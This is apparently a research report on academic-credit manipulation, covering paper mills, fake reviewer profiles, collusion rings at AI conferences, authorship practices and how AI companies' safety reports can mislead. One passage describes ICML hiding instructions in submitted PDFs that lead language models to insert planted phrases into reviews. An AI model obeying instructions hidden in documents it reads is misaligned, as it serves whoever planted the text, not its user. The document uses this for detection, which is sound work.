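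According to Richardson and colleagues, the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, compared with 15 years for scientific papers as a whole. They acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the growth.

An editor on the list is not necessarily corrupt. *PLOS ONE* lets authors recommend editors, so a mill could keep recommending one who is careless or overworked. Some fields also have more fraud than others, and the researchers had enough data to check for this only in cell biology. Their threshold allowed for about 5% false alarms, or roughly one of the 22 editors.

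### Patterns that implicate innocent people

Crude responses to citation gaming can punish a whole field. In mathematics, many citations to the leading papers came from the authors' own institutions, often through journals with little quality control. HKU's *Unmasking and Combating Publishing Malpractices 2* explains that Clarivate excluded mathematics from its influential list of highly cited researchers in November 2023. Mathematicians who had earned their citations lost their places too.

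In a 2026 case, Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found that a new preprint citing her work was a reworded copy of a paper she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The preprint's six listed authors did not exist. It cited many irrelevant papers, and a researcher at a Chinese university gained the most. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reported that one of his conference papers had 91 citations, nearly all from preprint servers. Liebel traced 15 fake preprints on one server, SSRN, to the genuine articles they copied. He also opened preprints elsewhere that supposedly cited the conference paper and found no reference to it.

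The researcher denies any involvement and suspects that someone impersonated him. He said he noticed the strange citations in November 2025, closed his Google Scholar profile and asked the servers to remove the preprints. A postgraduate student in Australia who gained citations also denied involvement. He asked SSRN to remove the preprint and told Baltes to ask the server which account had submitted it. SSRN has since removed all 15 fakes.

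The citations show who stood to gain, but anyone can upload a preprint that cites someone else. Liebel and Baltes noted that a person could use the same method to make a colleague look like a fraud. A mill could also cite respected outsiders to make its reference lists look natural. Account and payment records would be much better evidence of who was responsible, but neither is public in this case.

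### Citations among AI companies and outside evaluators

AI safety is a small field, so dense mutual citation would arise even if everyone were honest. A company's system card cites the outside evaluator that tested the model, and the evaluator's report cites the system card for its description of the model. If five organisations all work together in this way, all ten possible pairs will cite each other, whereas no pair did in the brokered pool of five clients.

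Specialised journals pose the same problem. In 2016, Thomson Reuters suspended a medical informatics journal from its rankings for distorting the citation counts of another journal from the same publisher (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2016), but heavy citation between two journals on one subject could also be innocent. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) therefore compares the citations journals exchange with the number expected given their scientific communities. AI safety has only a dozen or so companies and evaluators, too few similar organisations to calculate an expected number. The test on *PLOS ONE* editors would not transfer easily either, because it relied on 702 retractions and no independent publisher retracts system cards.

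A more useful trace would be a citation that does not support the claim attached to it. A system card might cite an evaluator's report as evidence that a safeguard works, when the evaluator tested an earlier version or did not test that safeguard. Another trace would be a safety test that a company and its partners cite repeatedly but nobody else has run, much like the cancer articles with many citations and few readers. System cards are few enough that someone could check their references by hand. A single mismatch might be a mistake, but repeated mismatches in favour of the same partner would justify asking whether the company and that partner had an undisclosed arrangement.

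## Investigations of manipulated peer review at AI conferences

AI companies publish much of their safety work at selective conferences, where acceptance is a safety credential because it is hard to get. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual acceptance rate at 15% to 25%. Authors therefore have a lot to gain from a friendly reviewer, and since 2024 investigators have caught people trying to arrange one.

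### How conferences find and assign reviewers

AI conferences have grown nearly tenfold in ten years. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's number, and its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

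No programme chair can personally know 28,000 reviewers, and conferences recruit many of them through open online forms, where volunteers enter their employer, publications and email address. The chairs check whether those publications qualify someone to review. Checking that the volunteer wrote them is much harder, because conferences have no practical way to verify thousands of identities online in the few days before they must assign papers.

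Software then matches reviewers to papers, using two kinds of information. One is a content score between 0 and 1, which measures how closely a paper resembles the reviewer's own work. The other is the reviewer's "bid", a statement of interest in reviewing that paper. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, published the formula their conference used:

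match score = (content score)^*b*,

where *b* depends on the bid. For a moderate match and a good one, it gives these results:

| Bid | *b* | Content score 0.5 | Content score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Willing | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| In a pinch | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| No bid | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Not willing | 20 | almost 0 | 0.01 |

A moderately matched reviewer who bid eagerly on a paper scores higher (0.84) than a better qualified one who did not bid (0.80). This is reasonable, because people write better reviews of papers they asked for. But bidding takes almost no effort, and the software cannot distinguish scientific interest from a private arrangement.

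### False reviewer profiles

OpenReview, a nonprofit platform, handles reviewing for most of the leading AI conferences. Its staff investigated suspicious reviewers at several conferences between February and April 2024, and again in April 2025. They found 94 profiles with false identities. In each case, a researcher had posed as someone else to review their own papers favourably. Some researchers had created several profiles, and others had traded reviews with a partner.

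A working university email address evidently shows only that someone has access to it, though many publishers treat it as proof of identity. OpenReview had confirmed that the person behind each of the 94 profiles controlled the address given. Of those addresses, 92 belonged to reputable universities and two used the domains of defunct institutions.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenReview's board, said that the platform blocked all 94 "before they could do any real damage". He made the remark in Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025), where he also guessed from experience that about one reviewer profile in 200 could be fake. At that rate, a committee the size of AAAI's would have 140 fake profiles, more than OpenReview found in two rounds of investigation across several conferences.

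Shah and colleagues proposed linking each reviewer to earlier publications, for example by requiring the same account for submitting papers and reviewing them. Established researchers could vouch for newcomers, and would share the consequences if the newcomer cheated. Organisers should look hard at profiles that appear shortly before a deadline, and universities should monitor the addresses people create under their names. OpenReview has adopted several of these measures, and AAAI required authors to use one account for all their submissions and reviews. University addresses still carry weight, however. The 2026 handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, explains that OpenReview automatically activates new profiles with an institutional address, while others wait up to two weeks for a moderator. (An active profile does not by itself make anyone a reviewer.)

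### Collusion rings

Reviewers can also cheat under their own names. Michael Littman, a computer scientist who had helped organise several large AI conferences, drew wide attention to collusion rings in a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM. Program chairs at an AI conference he did not name had documented a group whose members told one another which papers were theirs, hid their connections and tried to review each other's work. Some members sent threatening messages to honest reviewers. Littman blamed the incentives, because some countries tie salaries and promotions to papers at particular conferences, and hard work does not guarantee acceptance when two committees judging the same paper often disagree.

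Littman described people who already knew each other, but *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reports that strangers now recruit partners in public. Xing and Brian collected posts on social platforms offering to trade favourable reviews. In August 2026, AAAI told its members that it had received evidence suggesting such pacts for its next conference (AAAI, 2026). It was investigating and warned that penalties ranged from rejection to bans of several years.

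It is not obvious why strangers would keep such a bargain. Suppose a favourable review is worth *v* to its recipient, and writing a dishonest one costs *c* in effort and risk. Each reviewer's payoff is then:

| | Partner writes a favourable review | Partner reviews honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer writes a favourable review | *v* − *c* | −*c* |
| Reviewer reviews honestly | *v* | 0 |

A reviewer is better off by *c* for being honest, whatever the partner does and however large *v* is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement should collapse. Xing and Brian think it survives because authors see the reviews of their own papers and the next deadline is only months away, so anyone who breaks a promise loses future partners. If they are right, colleagues should sustain such favours more easily than strangers, because colleagues expect to deal with each other for years. The same would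 apply to two teams at an AI company that approve each other's safety tests.

Organisers can make collusion harder by giving up some control over who reviews what. If a ring has 20 members in a pool of 10,000 reviewers, and the conference randomly assigns three reviewers to each paper, the chance that a member's paper goes to an ally is about

3 × 19 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.6%.

Doubling the pool halves that chance, so growth makes the conference safer, but bidding removes this protection. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of conferences in *When Reviews Gate Access*. A ring of this size won 0.243% of its papers through collusion when assignment was random, but 71.0% when the conference granted 30% of the allies' bids.

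Purely random assignment would send many papers to people who know little about them, so AAAI used a partly random method in the main round of its 2026 conference, with a penalty for assigning two people each other's papers when both had bid to review them. This method produced no such pairs and kept 97.2% of the best achievable match quality. The previous year's method would have produced 950 pairs. That number doesn't measure collusion, because two specialists in a small field will naturally want to read each other's work. AI safety has many such specialists, so the penalty will sometimes prevent honest safety researchers from getting their best qualified reviewer.

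These conferences do not let authors choose their reviewers, and all these defences exist to stop them from doing so covertly. By contrast, an AI company that wants an outside evaluation of its model picks the evaluator itself.

### The leak at ICLR 2026

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting. On 27 November 2025, while authors and reviewers were discussing the papers, the organisers learned that a bug in OpenReview could reveal the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior researchers who recommend which papers to accept). OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the total, and was circulating them. The next morning the organisers found public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

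Reports of authors and reviewers trying to collude arrived immediately. ICLR also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers froze the discussion, gave every paper a new area chair, and restored all reviews and scores to their state before the discussion began. They chose that point because some people may have known of the bug since 11 November.

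OpenReview and ICLR banned the person who had spread the names. In a March 2026 retrospective, ICLR said it had investigated every reported case of collusion, threats or harassment. It banned the offenders who belonged to its own community and rejected their papers, but many cases came from outside it. ICLR did not publish the number of offenders.

The reports came as soon as the names became known, which suggests that anonymity had been restraining people. But the organisers were also looking for misconduct more closely that week than ever before, and some of what they found may have begun earlier.

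ICLR was reassured that its final decisions followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, but this is weak evidence. When Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers at which 5% of reviewers colluded, the most sophisticated colluders displaced 70 honest papers, yet the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed because the papers that gained and lost places were all close to the borderline. The restored scores are a better reason for confidence because they predate the leak.

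The same bug affected other conferences, apparently less severely. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* reported nine papers for which someone had obtained a senior reviewer's identity. The organisers replaced those reviewers as a precaution, although they had no evidence that the papers' authors were responsible.

### The ICML 2026 rejections

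The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of its submissions, because of the conduct of their "reciprocal reviewers". Each paper must have a nominated reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other people's submissions in return. ICML let reviewers state a preference between a rule that banned language models from reviewing and one that allowed them for limited purposes, such as polishing the text. It applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either rule would suit them.

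The organisers then hid instructions in each submitted PDF, invisible to a person but readable by a language model, to include two particular phrases in the review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer would almost never write both by accident. The organisers put the probability of even one false accusation in the whole exercise at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review.

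Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, reported 795 reviews that broke the ban, by 506 reviewers. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected their 497 papers. (The first version of the announcement attributed the papers to all 506, and some accounts still repeat that figure. The organisers corrected it on 26 March.)

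These reviewers broke a promise, but they did not commit the kind of fraud OpenReview uncovered. Pasting a stranger's paper into a chatbot saves a reviewer time but does nothing for their own submission. The organisers said they were making no judgement about anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews. Only 51 of the 506 had used AI in more than half their reviews, so most had probably used it only once or twice. The 497 rejected papers are the largest number in any of these investigations, but they should not be counted as manipulated papers.

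Lazy reviewing still weakens the credential, because an accepted paper may have had one fewer careful reader than its authors suppose. The penalty also falls on co-authors who did nothing wrong, because they lose the paper too. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned group leaders that for outright abuse such as collusion, ICML may go further and reject every paper by any author of the offending one, whether or not that author knew about the abuse. A senior researcher at an AI company who is named on twenty submissions therefore has a strong reason to know what the junior co-authors are doing. The rule would also make it risky for a manager to accept a place on a paper as a favour.

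### How this differs from the IEEE conferences

Paper mill customers buy authorship of someone else's paper, usually at a conference with weak reviewing. The people behind the false profiles wanted good reviews for their own papers at conferences that reject most submissions. They did not need a seller, because a researcher who is both author and reviewer can trade favourable reviews with another researcher. Strangers may advertise for a partner, but colleagues can arrange a trade privately and leave no advertisement for investigators to find.

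Authorship slots are also harder to sell at selective conferences. A mill can offer a place on an IEEE paper that a conference has already accepted. But NeurIPS allows no additions or removals to the author list after the submission deadline, so a customer would have to buy before knowing whether the paper would be accepted. At an acceptance rate of 25%, a seller would need about four submissions for each paper published and could not promise any customer a publication.

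The bribes at ICLR are the only sign of a paid trade. It is not publicly known whether the outsiders worked for authors, for a business or for themselves. If some were brokers, they were selling acceptance rather than authorship, and they approached reviewers only after the reviewers' names had leaked.

AI company researchers submit papers to these conferences and review for them, and they have the same incentives to cheat as other researchers. The organisers have not named the offenders' employers, so the cases are not evidence for or against misconduct by company staff. But they show that researchers can inflate their records by trading favours, and teams inside a company might do the same.

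### Why nobody knows how common it is

The rate of fraud cannot be calculated from OpenReview's 94 profiles and the pool of thousands they came from. Staff investigated the profiles that looked suspicious, and a more skilful impostor would have escaped notice. In a discussion published by AIhub (2025), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich described a similar problem with preprints. He said moderators had found problems in perhaps five or ten of about 15,000 machine learning papers, but "we don't have any measure of our missed alarms".

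ICML comes closest to a real measurement because it planted hidden phrases in every paper. The 795 reviews it detected are a minimum, because some models ignore hidden instructions, a reviewer who rewrote the text would have escaped detection, and the method was public for most of the reviewing period. These made up about 1% of all reviews, but the share must have been higher among reviewers who had agreed to the ban, since only they could break it.

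No similar trap exists for a private agreement between two people. Conferences keep bids and assignments confidential, and researchers have no set of confirmed cases to learn from. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) therefore tested its method on collusion that the researchers had added to the data. Xing and Brian tried four kinds of detector on their simulated conference, which had 9,000 reviewers, about 450 of them dishonest. Their best result implies that a detector would catch roughly 170 of the 450 and wrongly flag about 430 honest people, so an organiser could not punish anyone on that basis.

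A random sample would give a better estimate, at least for false profiles. A conference could pick 1,000 reviewers at random and check each one's identity by video call. If Shah's guess is right, about five would be impostors.

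## Paid research programmes and authorship credit in AI companies

The best-known dispute about buying a publication record at the leading AI conferences concerns Algoverse, which charges students $3,325 for a 12-week online research programme. Its founder, Kevin Zhu, recently finished a bachelor's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, and claimed authorship of 113 AI papers in 2025. Drawing on the Guardian's reporting, Landymore writes in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* that 89 of them were on the NeurIPS programme in a single week that December. General (2026) reports in *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers* that Algoverse works mainly with high school students, many of whom appear as Zhu's co-authors.

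### How many were workshop papers

NeurIPS has a main conference, which rejects most submissions, and dozens of workshops, which are smaller meetings on one subject with their own organisers and reviewers. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a forum post for people seeking safety jobs, explains that workshops ask for less impressive results and accept papers more readily. A count of "NeurIPS papers" therefore means little unless it separates main conference papers from workshop papers.

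On 27 October 2025, Algoverse (2025) published a list of its NeurIPS acceptances under a headline announcing 60 unique papers by 230 students. The list has 63 entries but only 54 different titles, because nine papers appear under two headings. All 54 were almost certainly workshop papers. The headings all look like workshop names or abbreviations of them. "Reliable ML", for example, is evidently the workshop that NeurIPS's *Downloads 2025* calls "Reliable ML from Unreliable Data". The list should also have included any papers accepted to the main conference, since NeurIPS had announced those decisions in September.

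The list is shorter than Zhu's figure of 89, but Algoverse was still expecting more acceptances in late October, when only workshop decisions were still pending. Most of the 89, and perhaps all, were probably workshop papers too.

Algoverse used to be clearer about which papers were in workshops. In October 2024 it announced that six teams had papers at "various NeurIPS 2024 Workshops" (Algoverse, 2024). A year later it left the word "workshop" out of the headline and introduction and described NeurIPS as the most prestigious conference in the field. On LinkedIn, Zhu advertised "100+ top conference papers in the past year". A reader who knows that the main conference rejects at least three papers in four would overestimate the achievement, although every paper may be genuine.

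Algoverse's acceptance rates can mislead in the same way. The company reports on its home page that 15 of 22 teams (68%) had papers accepted in autumn 2024, and 14 of 20 (70%) the following winter. It calls these rates comparable to the 30–50% it says is typical for established institutions at top conferences. But if most of its teams submitted to workshops, their papers were easier to get accepted.

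### What the founder did and what the students paid for

Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, started the public argument with a LinkedIn post saying that he could not carefully read 100 technical papers in a year, let alone help write them. He later told the Guardian that the papers were a "disaster" and that Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to them. He suspected that AI tools had produced much of the work. The papers covered subjects as varied as skin lesions, Indonesian dialects and the location of nomadic herders in Africa. General reported that researchers familiar with those fields would normally expect so much work to take years.

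A rough calculation shows what Zhu could have done. A full working year has about 2,000 hours, so even if he had spent all of it on the papers, each would have received

2,000 ÷ 113 ≈ 18 hours.

The students put in far more time. Algoverse's *AI Research Program* describes teams of three or four who work 5 to 10 hours a week for 12 weeks, or 180 to 480 hours per team. In 18 hours an experienced researcher could discuss a plan and comment on two drafts, but could not run many experiments, and Zhu also had a company to manage.

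Zhu defended the programme in a comment under the *Roadmap* post, writing that tuition pays for mentoring, advice and computing power, much as it does on a master's degree. He argued that university laboratories are out of reach for many students, particularly those at high school or less well-known universities, and that Algoverse gives scholarships to some who cannot pay. He also said that his company does not control acceptance and that its papers met the same standard as everyone else's. He did not explain in the comment what he had contributed to each paper. When the Guardian asked whether AI had written them, he neither confirmed nor denied it, but said his teams used ordinary tools and "sometimes language models for copy-editing or improving clarity".

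One question is whether Zhu earned his place on 113 papers. Heads of large laboratories are often listed on everything their groups publish, and people disagree about whether supervision alone justifies this. ICML tells authors to include everyone who "made a significant contribution to the research" and no one else. Choosing the question and correcting the method might meet that standard, but running the company that employs the mentor would not.

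The other question is whether the students bought authorship. On the company's own description, they did something quite different from what a paper mill's customers do:

| | Paper mill | Algoverse, by its own account | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A ghostwriter or a piece of software | The students, with a mentor's help | Drafts and the history of the code |
| When the customer joins | Often after someone has written the paper | Before the team has chosen its question | Dates of enrolment and first drafts |
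| What the money buys | A numbered place in the author list | Teaching, computing power and help with submission | Whether a student who pays but does no work stays on the paper |

The last row matters most. If a student who contributes nothing still becomes an author, that student has paid for an authorship slot, whatever the rest of the team did. If Algoverse removes such students, it sells tuition with a good chance of publication.

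The available evidence slightly favours the second description. A team of four pays up to $13,300 in fees, more than twenty times what a mill might earn from an IEEE paper and enough to pay a mentor for real work. Former students describe reading papers to find a gap in the research and coding together late at night, but the company chose which testimonials to print. Algoverse also says that OpenAI used one team's paper in PaperBench, a test of whether AI models can reproduce published research, and contacted a student author about it. A paper is useful for that test only if its experiment works. But this is a single successful paper, which the company had good reason to mention.

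Algoverse does resemble a paper mill in what its customers want. It advertises better prospects of admission to top universities, and notes that two PaperBench authors later got places at Stanford. A conference's name alone may impress an admissions officer who cannot judge a machine learning paper, just as a Scopus entry may impress a promotion committee.

### Safety fellowships and the value of a workshop paper

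Algoverse also runs an AI safety programme, which started in the winter of 2025–26. It is free to participants, and Zhu says philanthropic organisations pay for it, though he did not name them.

The paid programme also produces safety research. Zhu wrote that a large fraction of its work is related to safety. The NeurIPS list is consistent with this, as roughly a third of the titles concern subjects such as deception, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). Algoverse lists researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among its principal investigators, so some students may get to know people at the companies where they hope to work.

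The *Roadmap* post ranks research output by its career value, placing main conference papers above workshop papers and first authorship above other author positions. It describes a progression of fellowships, which are temporary research posts with a mentor. Part-time, unpaid fellowships are easier to enter, and the largest, SPAR, accepts about 20% of applicants. Paid fellowships are much harder to enter. The author's impression, based on anecdotes, is that the median person accepted to one has at least one first-author paper at the main venue of a top conference, or the equivalent.

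If that is right, a workshop paper with four authors might help someone reach the lower steps but would do little at the top. The effect should also weaken as more applicants have one. But 230 student CVs that list a NeurIPS paper could still mislead a reviewer who has two minutes per application and does not check which part of NeurIPS accepted the paper.

Anthropic pays the participants in its own fellowship instead of charging them. In autumn 2025 it took 32 people from more than 2,000 applicants, or at most 1.6%. Anthropic says it considers people of any background or career stage, so a publication is not a formal requirement. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from the fellowship. That is close to Algoverse's figures of 68% and 70% of teams, although the measures differ. A high publication rate therefore cannot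 show whether a programme sells credit or selects and pays good researchers.

### Gift authorship and long author lists

People inside an AI company can get credit without paying for it when a team names them as authors even though they did not contribute enough to deserve it, a practice called gift authorship. The recipient might be a manager whose approval the team needs, or a colleague who will return the favour. A team might also add a famous researcher so that more people read the paper. It could list an academic partner in return for the use of a university's name, which makes the work look more independent than it was.

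The other authors are the people most likely to object to such an exchange, because they lose some credit. Suppose readers divide the credit for a paper equally among its *n* authors. Adding one name then costs each of the others

1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)).

If credit is split equally, adding a gift author to a four-author paper takes 5% of the paper's total credit from each original author, or a fifth of what they had. On a 200-author paper, each loses about 0.0025%, and nobody would bother to complain. The gift author also gets less credit on the 200-author paper, about half a percent. But a recruiter who simply counts papers gives every author full credit, so the gift author gains as much from that paper as from the one with four authors.

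Author lists of that size are common for the reports that accompany new models. *EverMine* (2026), a paper on automated research, cites a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that lists the company as first author, followed by more than a hundred people. Most of the names are in alphabetical order by first name, so a place near the front does not indicate a larger contribution, and a paper mill could not charge extra for it. Someone who wants to know what a particular person did has to ask that person or a colleague.

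Contribution statements are meant to help with this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate a core team from people who only analysed logs and from outside collaborators. They say who had the idea, who built the AI agents and who drafted the text, and the core team accepts responsibility for the whole paper. They also list their uses of AI, including copyediting and coding. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which describes a system called The AI Scientist, lists each author's contributions separately. Some authors designed and coded a central component. Another author's contributions include helping to run experiments and checking the code behind AI-generated papers.

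Authors write their own contribution statements, so a dishonest team can invent a contribution as easily as it can add a name. Inventing a contribution is riskier, however, because it requires more specific claims, and an interviewer can ask someone who "coded the automated reviewer" how it worked. Vague entries such as "supervised the project" are harder to test, and a team would probably write one for a manager who had done very little.

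A company could avoid the question of who gets credit by putting only its own name on a paper, without the list of staff that DeepSeek added. That would leave no authorship slots to give away, but it would also make it harder to find out who ran a particular experiment. For a safety test, that may matter more than who gets the credit.

ALife, a conference on artificial life, and its publisher, MIT Press, forbid naming a model as an author, on the grounds that an AI tool cannot take ethical and legal responsibility for a paper. COPE takes the same position. A model's byline on an impressive result is good publicity for the company that sells the model, though it is not gift authorship in the usual sense, because a model has no career to advance. If a company credited a safety paper to its model, readers could not treat the paper as evidence of the model's abilities without knowing how much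 of the work the staff had done.

### How much safety research companies publish

If companies were trying to inflate their safety credentials the way universities inflate their rankings, one would expect many papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covering five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used OpenAI's o3-mini language model to help identify the work on safety and reliability, and did not count system cards.

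They found 383 safety and reliability papers with an author at one of the companies and 795 with an author at one of the universities. The company figure is about 73 a year, or 15 for each company. Zhu put his name on more papers in 2025 than all five companies together published on safety in an average year. (The average hides any growth over the period, and the researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website by hand, so the true number is somewhat higher.)

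The share of safety work is less certain because it is unclear whether the study's totals for all generative AI papers include the safety papers. If they do, safety made up 18% of the companies' papers and 13% of the universities'. If they do not, the figures are 15% and 12%. Either way, the companies devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety.

Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper by author affiliation. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations. This stops every institution on a long author list from claiming the whole paper, but gift authorship could still distort the measure. If OpenAI added two managers who had not contributed to that paper, its share would rise from half to two thirds, and the other institutions would lose a third of their credit. Nothing suggests that anyone does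 this, and few people at a company would have a reason to care about such a measure.

After this adjustment, the universities had 3,578 papers on generative AI with 78,858 citations, or 22 per paper. The companies had 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations, or 78 per paper. Anthropic and OpenAI had 62 and 64 papers respectively over the whole period. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. One explanation is that thousands of researchers use these companies' models and methods and cite the papers that introduced them. This is simpler than supposing a citation cartel, although a cartel could in principle produce such figures.

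The papers' subjects are more concerning than their number. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment (making a model behave as intended) and testing before release, while work on ethics and bias had come to be done almost entirely at universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with what the researchers considered high-stakes issues after release, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liability.

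Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of this, since a company has little to gain from publicising harm done by its own product. That may well be part of the reason, but companies also have privileged access to unreleased models, so they would probably specialise in testing before release even if they had no wish to hide anything. Given the low university figure, lack of data may also be a cause. The researchers themselves stress that outsiders cannot get the usage records they would need. The companies hold those records, however, so lack of data does not excuse them.

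### Research that companies hold back

AI companies do not publish all their research, as someone who wanted the longest possible list of papers would. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collected accounts from people who had worked at these companies. Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. "Most of the work which is done isn't published," he added, and he thought OpenAI should do more to get it out.

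Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Gao's and French-Owen's accounts can both be true, because French-Owen was describing all safety work and Gao a small part of it. Gao also warned that he might be unusually willing to ignore pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to such risks.

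In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Strauss and colleagues add that companies typically require approval before publication when they give academics access to their systems, so the same caution can extend to work by outsiders.

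Companies have good reasons to hold some of this work back. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals, and one on how a model works could help a competitor build a stronger one. Writing a paper also takes weeks, and much safety engineering consists of small improvements that no conference would accept. The post's author thinks such reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work. A company may also have less admirable reasons, such as keeping a safety method as a selling point or avoiding questions about why it has not adopted an expensive one. Makers of self-driving cars seem to think this way. In interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (April 2025), people in that industry treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

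All this fits selective reporting much better than the idea that AI companies are racing to publish as many safety papers as possible. Suppose half of a company's safety studies reflect well on its models, and it publishes 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Then 80% of its published studies will be favourable, even though each one is honest and the company has published only half of its work. These rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

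Secrecy could also make gift authorship more tempting. A researcher who has spent two years on work that the company will not release has nothing to show the next employer. This makes a place on one of the few papers it does publish more valuable, and the manager who controls the author list can give that place away.

An outsider could measure selective reporting with fairly little information. If a company recorded the title and purpose of every safety study when it began, an auditor under a confidentiality agreement could later compare the published studies with the unpublished ones. The auditor would need to reveal only how many studies the company had held back and how many of those had unfavourable results, without disclosing any dangerous details.

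## What analyses of AI companies' safety reports have found

AI companies choose which studies to publish and what goes into their safety reports. Every system card depends on dozens of decisions about what to test and how, and different but equally honest decisions might have made the same model look more dangerous. Researchers have started to measure how much these decisions matter, usually by re-examining tests that a company has already published.

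### How a test becomes a published claim

A company that wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon has to make six decisions before it can publish an answer. At each one, it can mislead readers without writing anything false.

The company first chooses which threat to test for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for these reports, gives the example of a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree. A company that tests only whether its model helps such beginners can truthfully report a low risk, even if a trained virologist could do much more harm with the same model.

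Nobody can safely test a threat such as biological weapons directly, so AI companies use substitutes such as exam questions about laboratory work. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, objected that Anthropic gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

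Even the answer format can change the conclusion. OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and had the model pick one correct answer to each. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, so OpenAI's readers would have seen no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to hide the improvement, because it had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after o3's release.

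The company also decides which version of the model to test. A model tested with its safeguards on may refuse to answer and get a low score, even though anyone who gets around the safeguards could still use the ability being tested. McCaslin and colleagues list this among the known faults of company reports.

The fourth decision is how hard to try to draw out the ability, which testers call elicitation. Prompts, tools and the number of attempts all affect the score. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of five, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is

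1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A company could accurately publish either 20% or 89%, but the higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can easily check which attempt worked. Reed and colleagues examined the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none of them fully described elicitation.

A score also needs a threshold above which the company would worry. A company that sets the threshold after seeing the score can simply set it higher. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but none of the three companies explained concretely which combination of results would have changed its overall conclusion. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. (On the virology test the experts had answered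 the harder format, so that comparison favours Gemini.)

Finally, the wording of a result can mislead. Companies sometimes write that a model scored "above human average" without explaining whether the humans were students or specialists. They can also report "no significant improvement" when an increase is real and dangerous but too small to be statistically significant. On a test of 33 questions, a new model would have to score about 24 percentage points more than a predecessor at around 50% for the difference to be significant, if the two sets of answers are independent.

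### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A company can also choose tests on which almost any more capable model would improve. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many safety benchmarks have this weakness. They tested 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted total of the results on which the models differed most. They used this total, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, as each model's capability score.

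They then checked whether a safety benchmark put the models in the same order as the capability score, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

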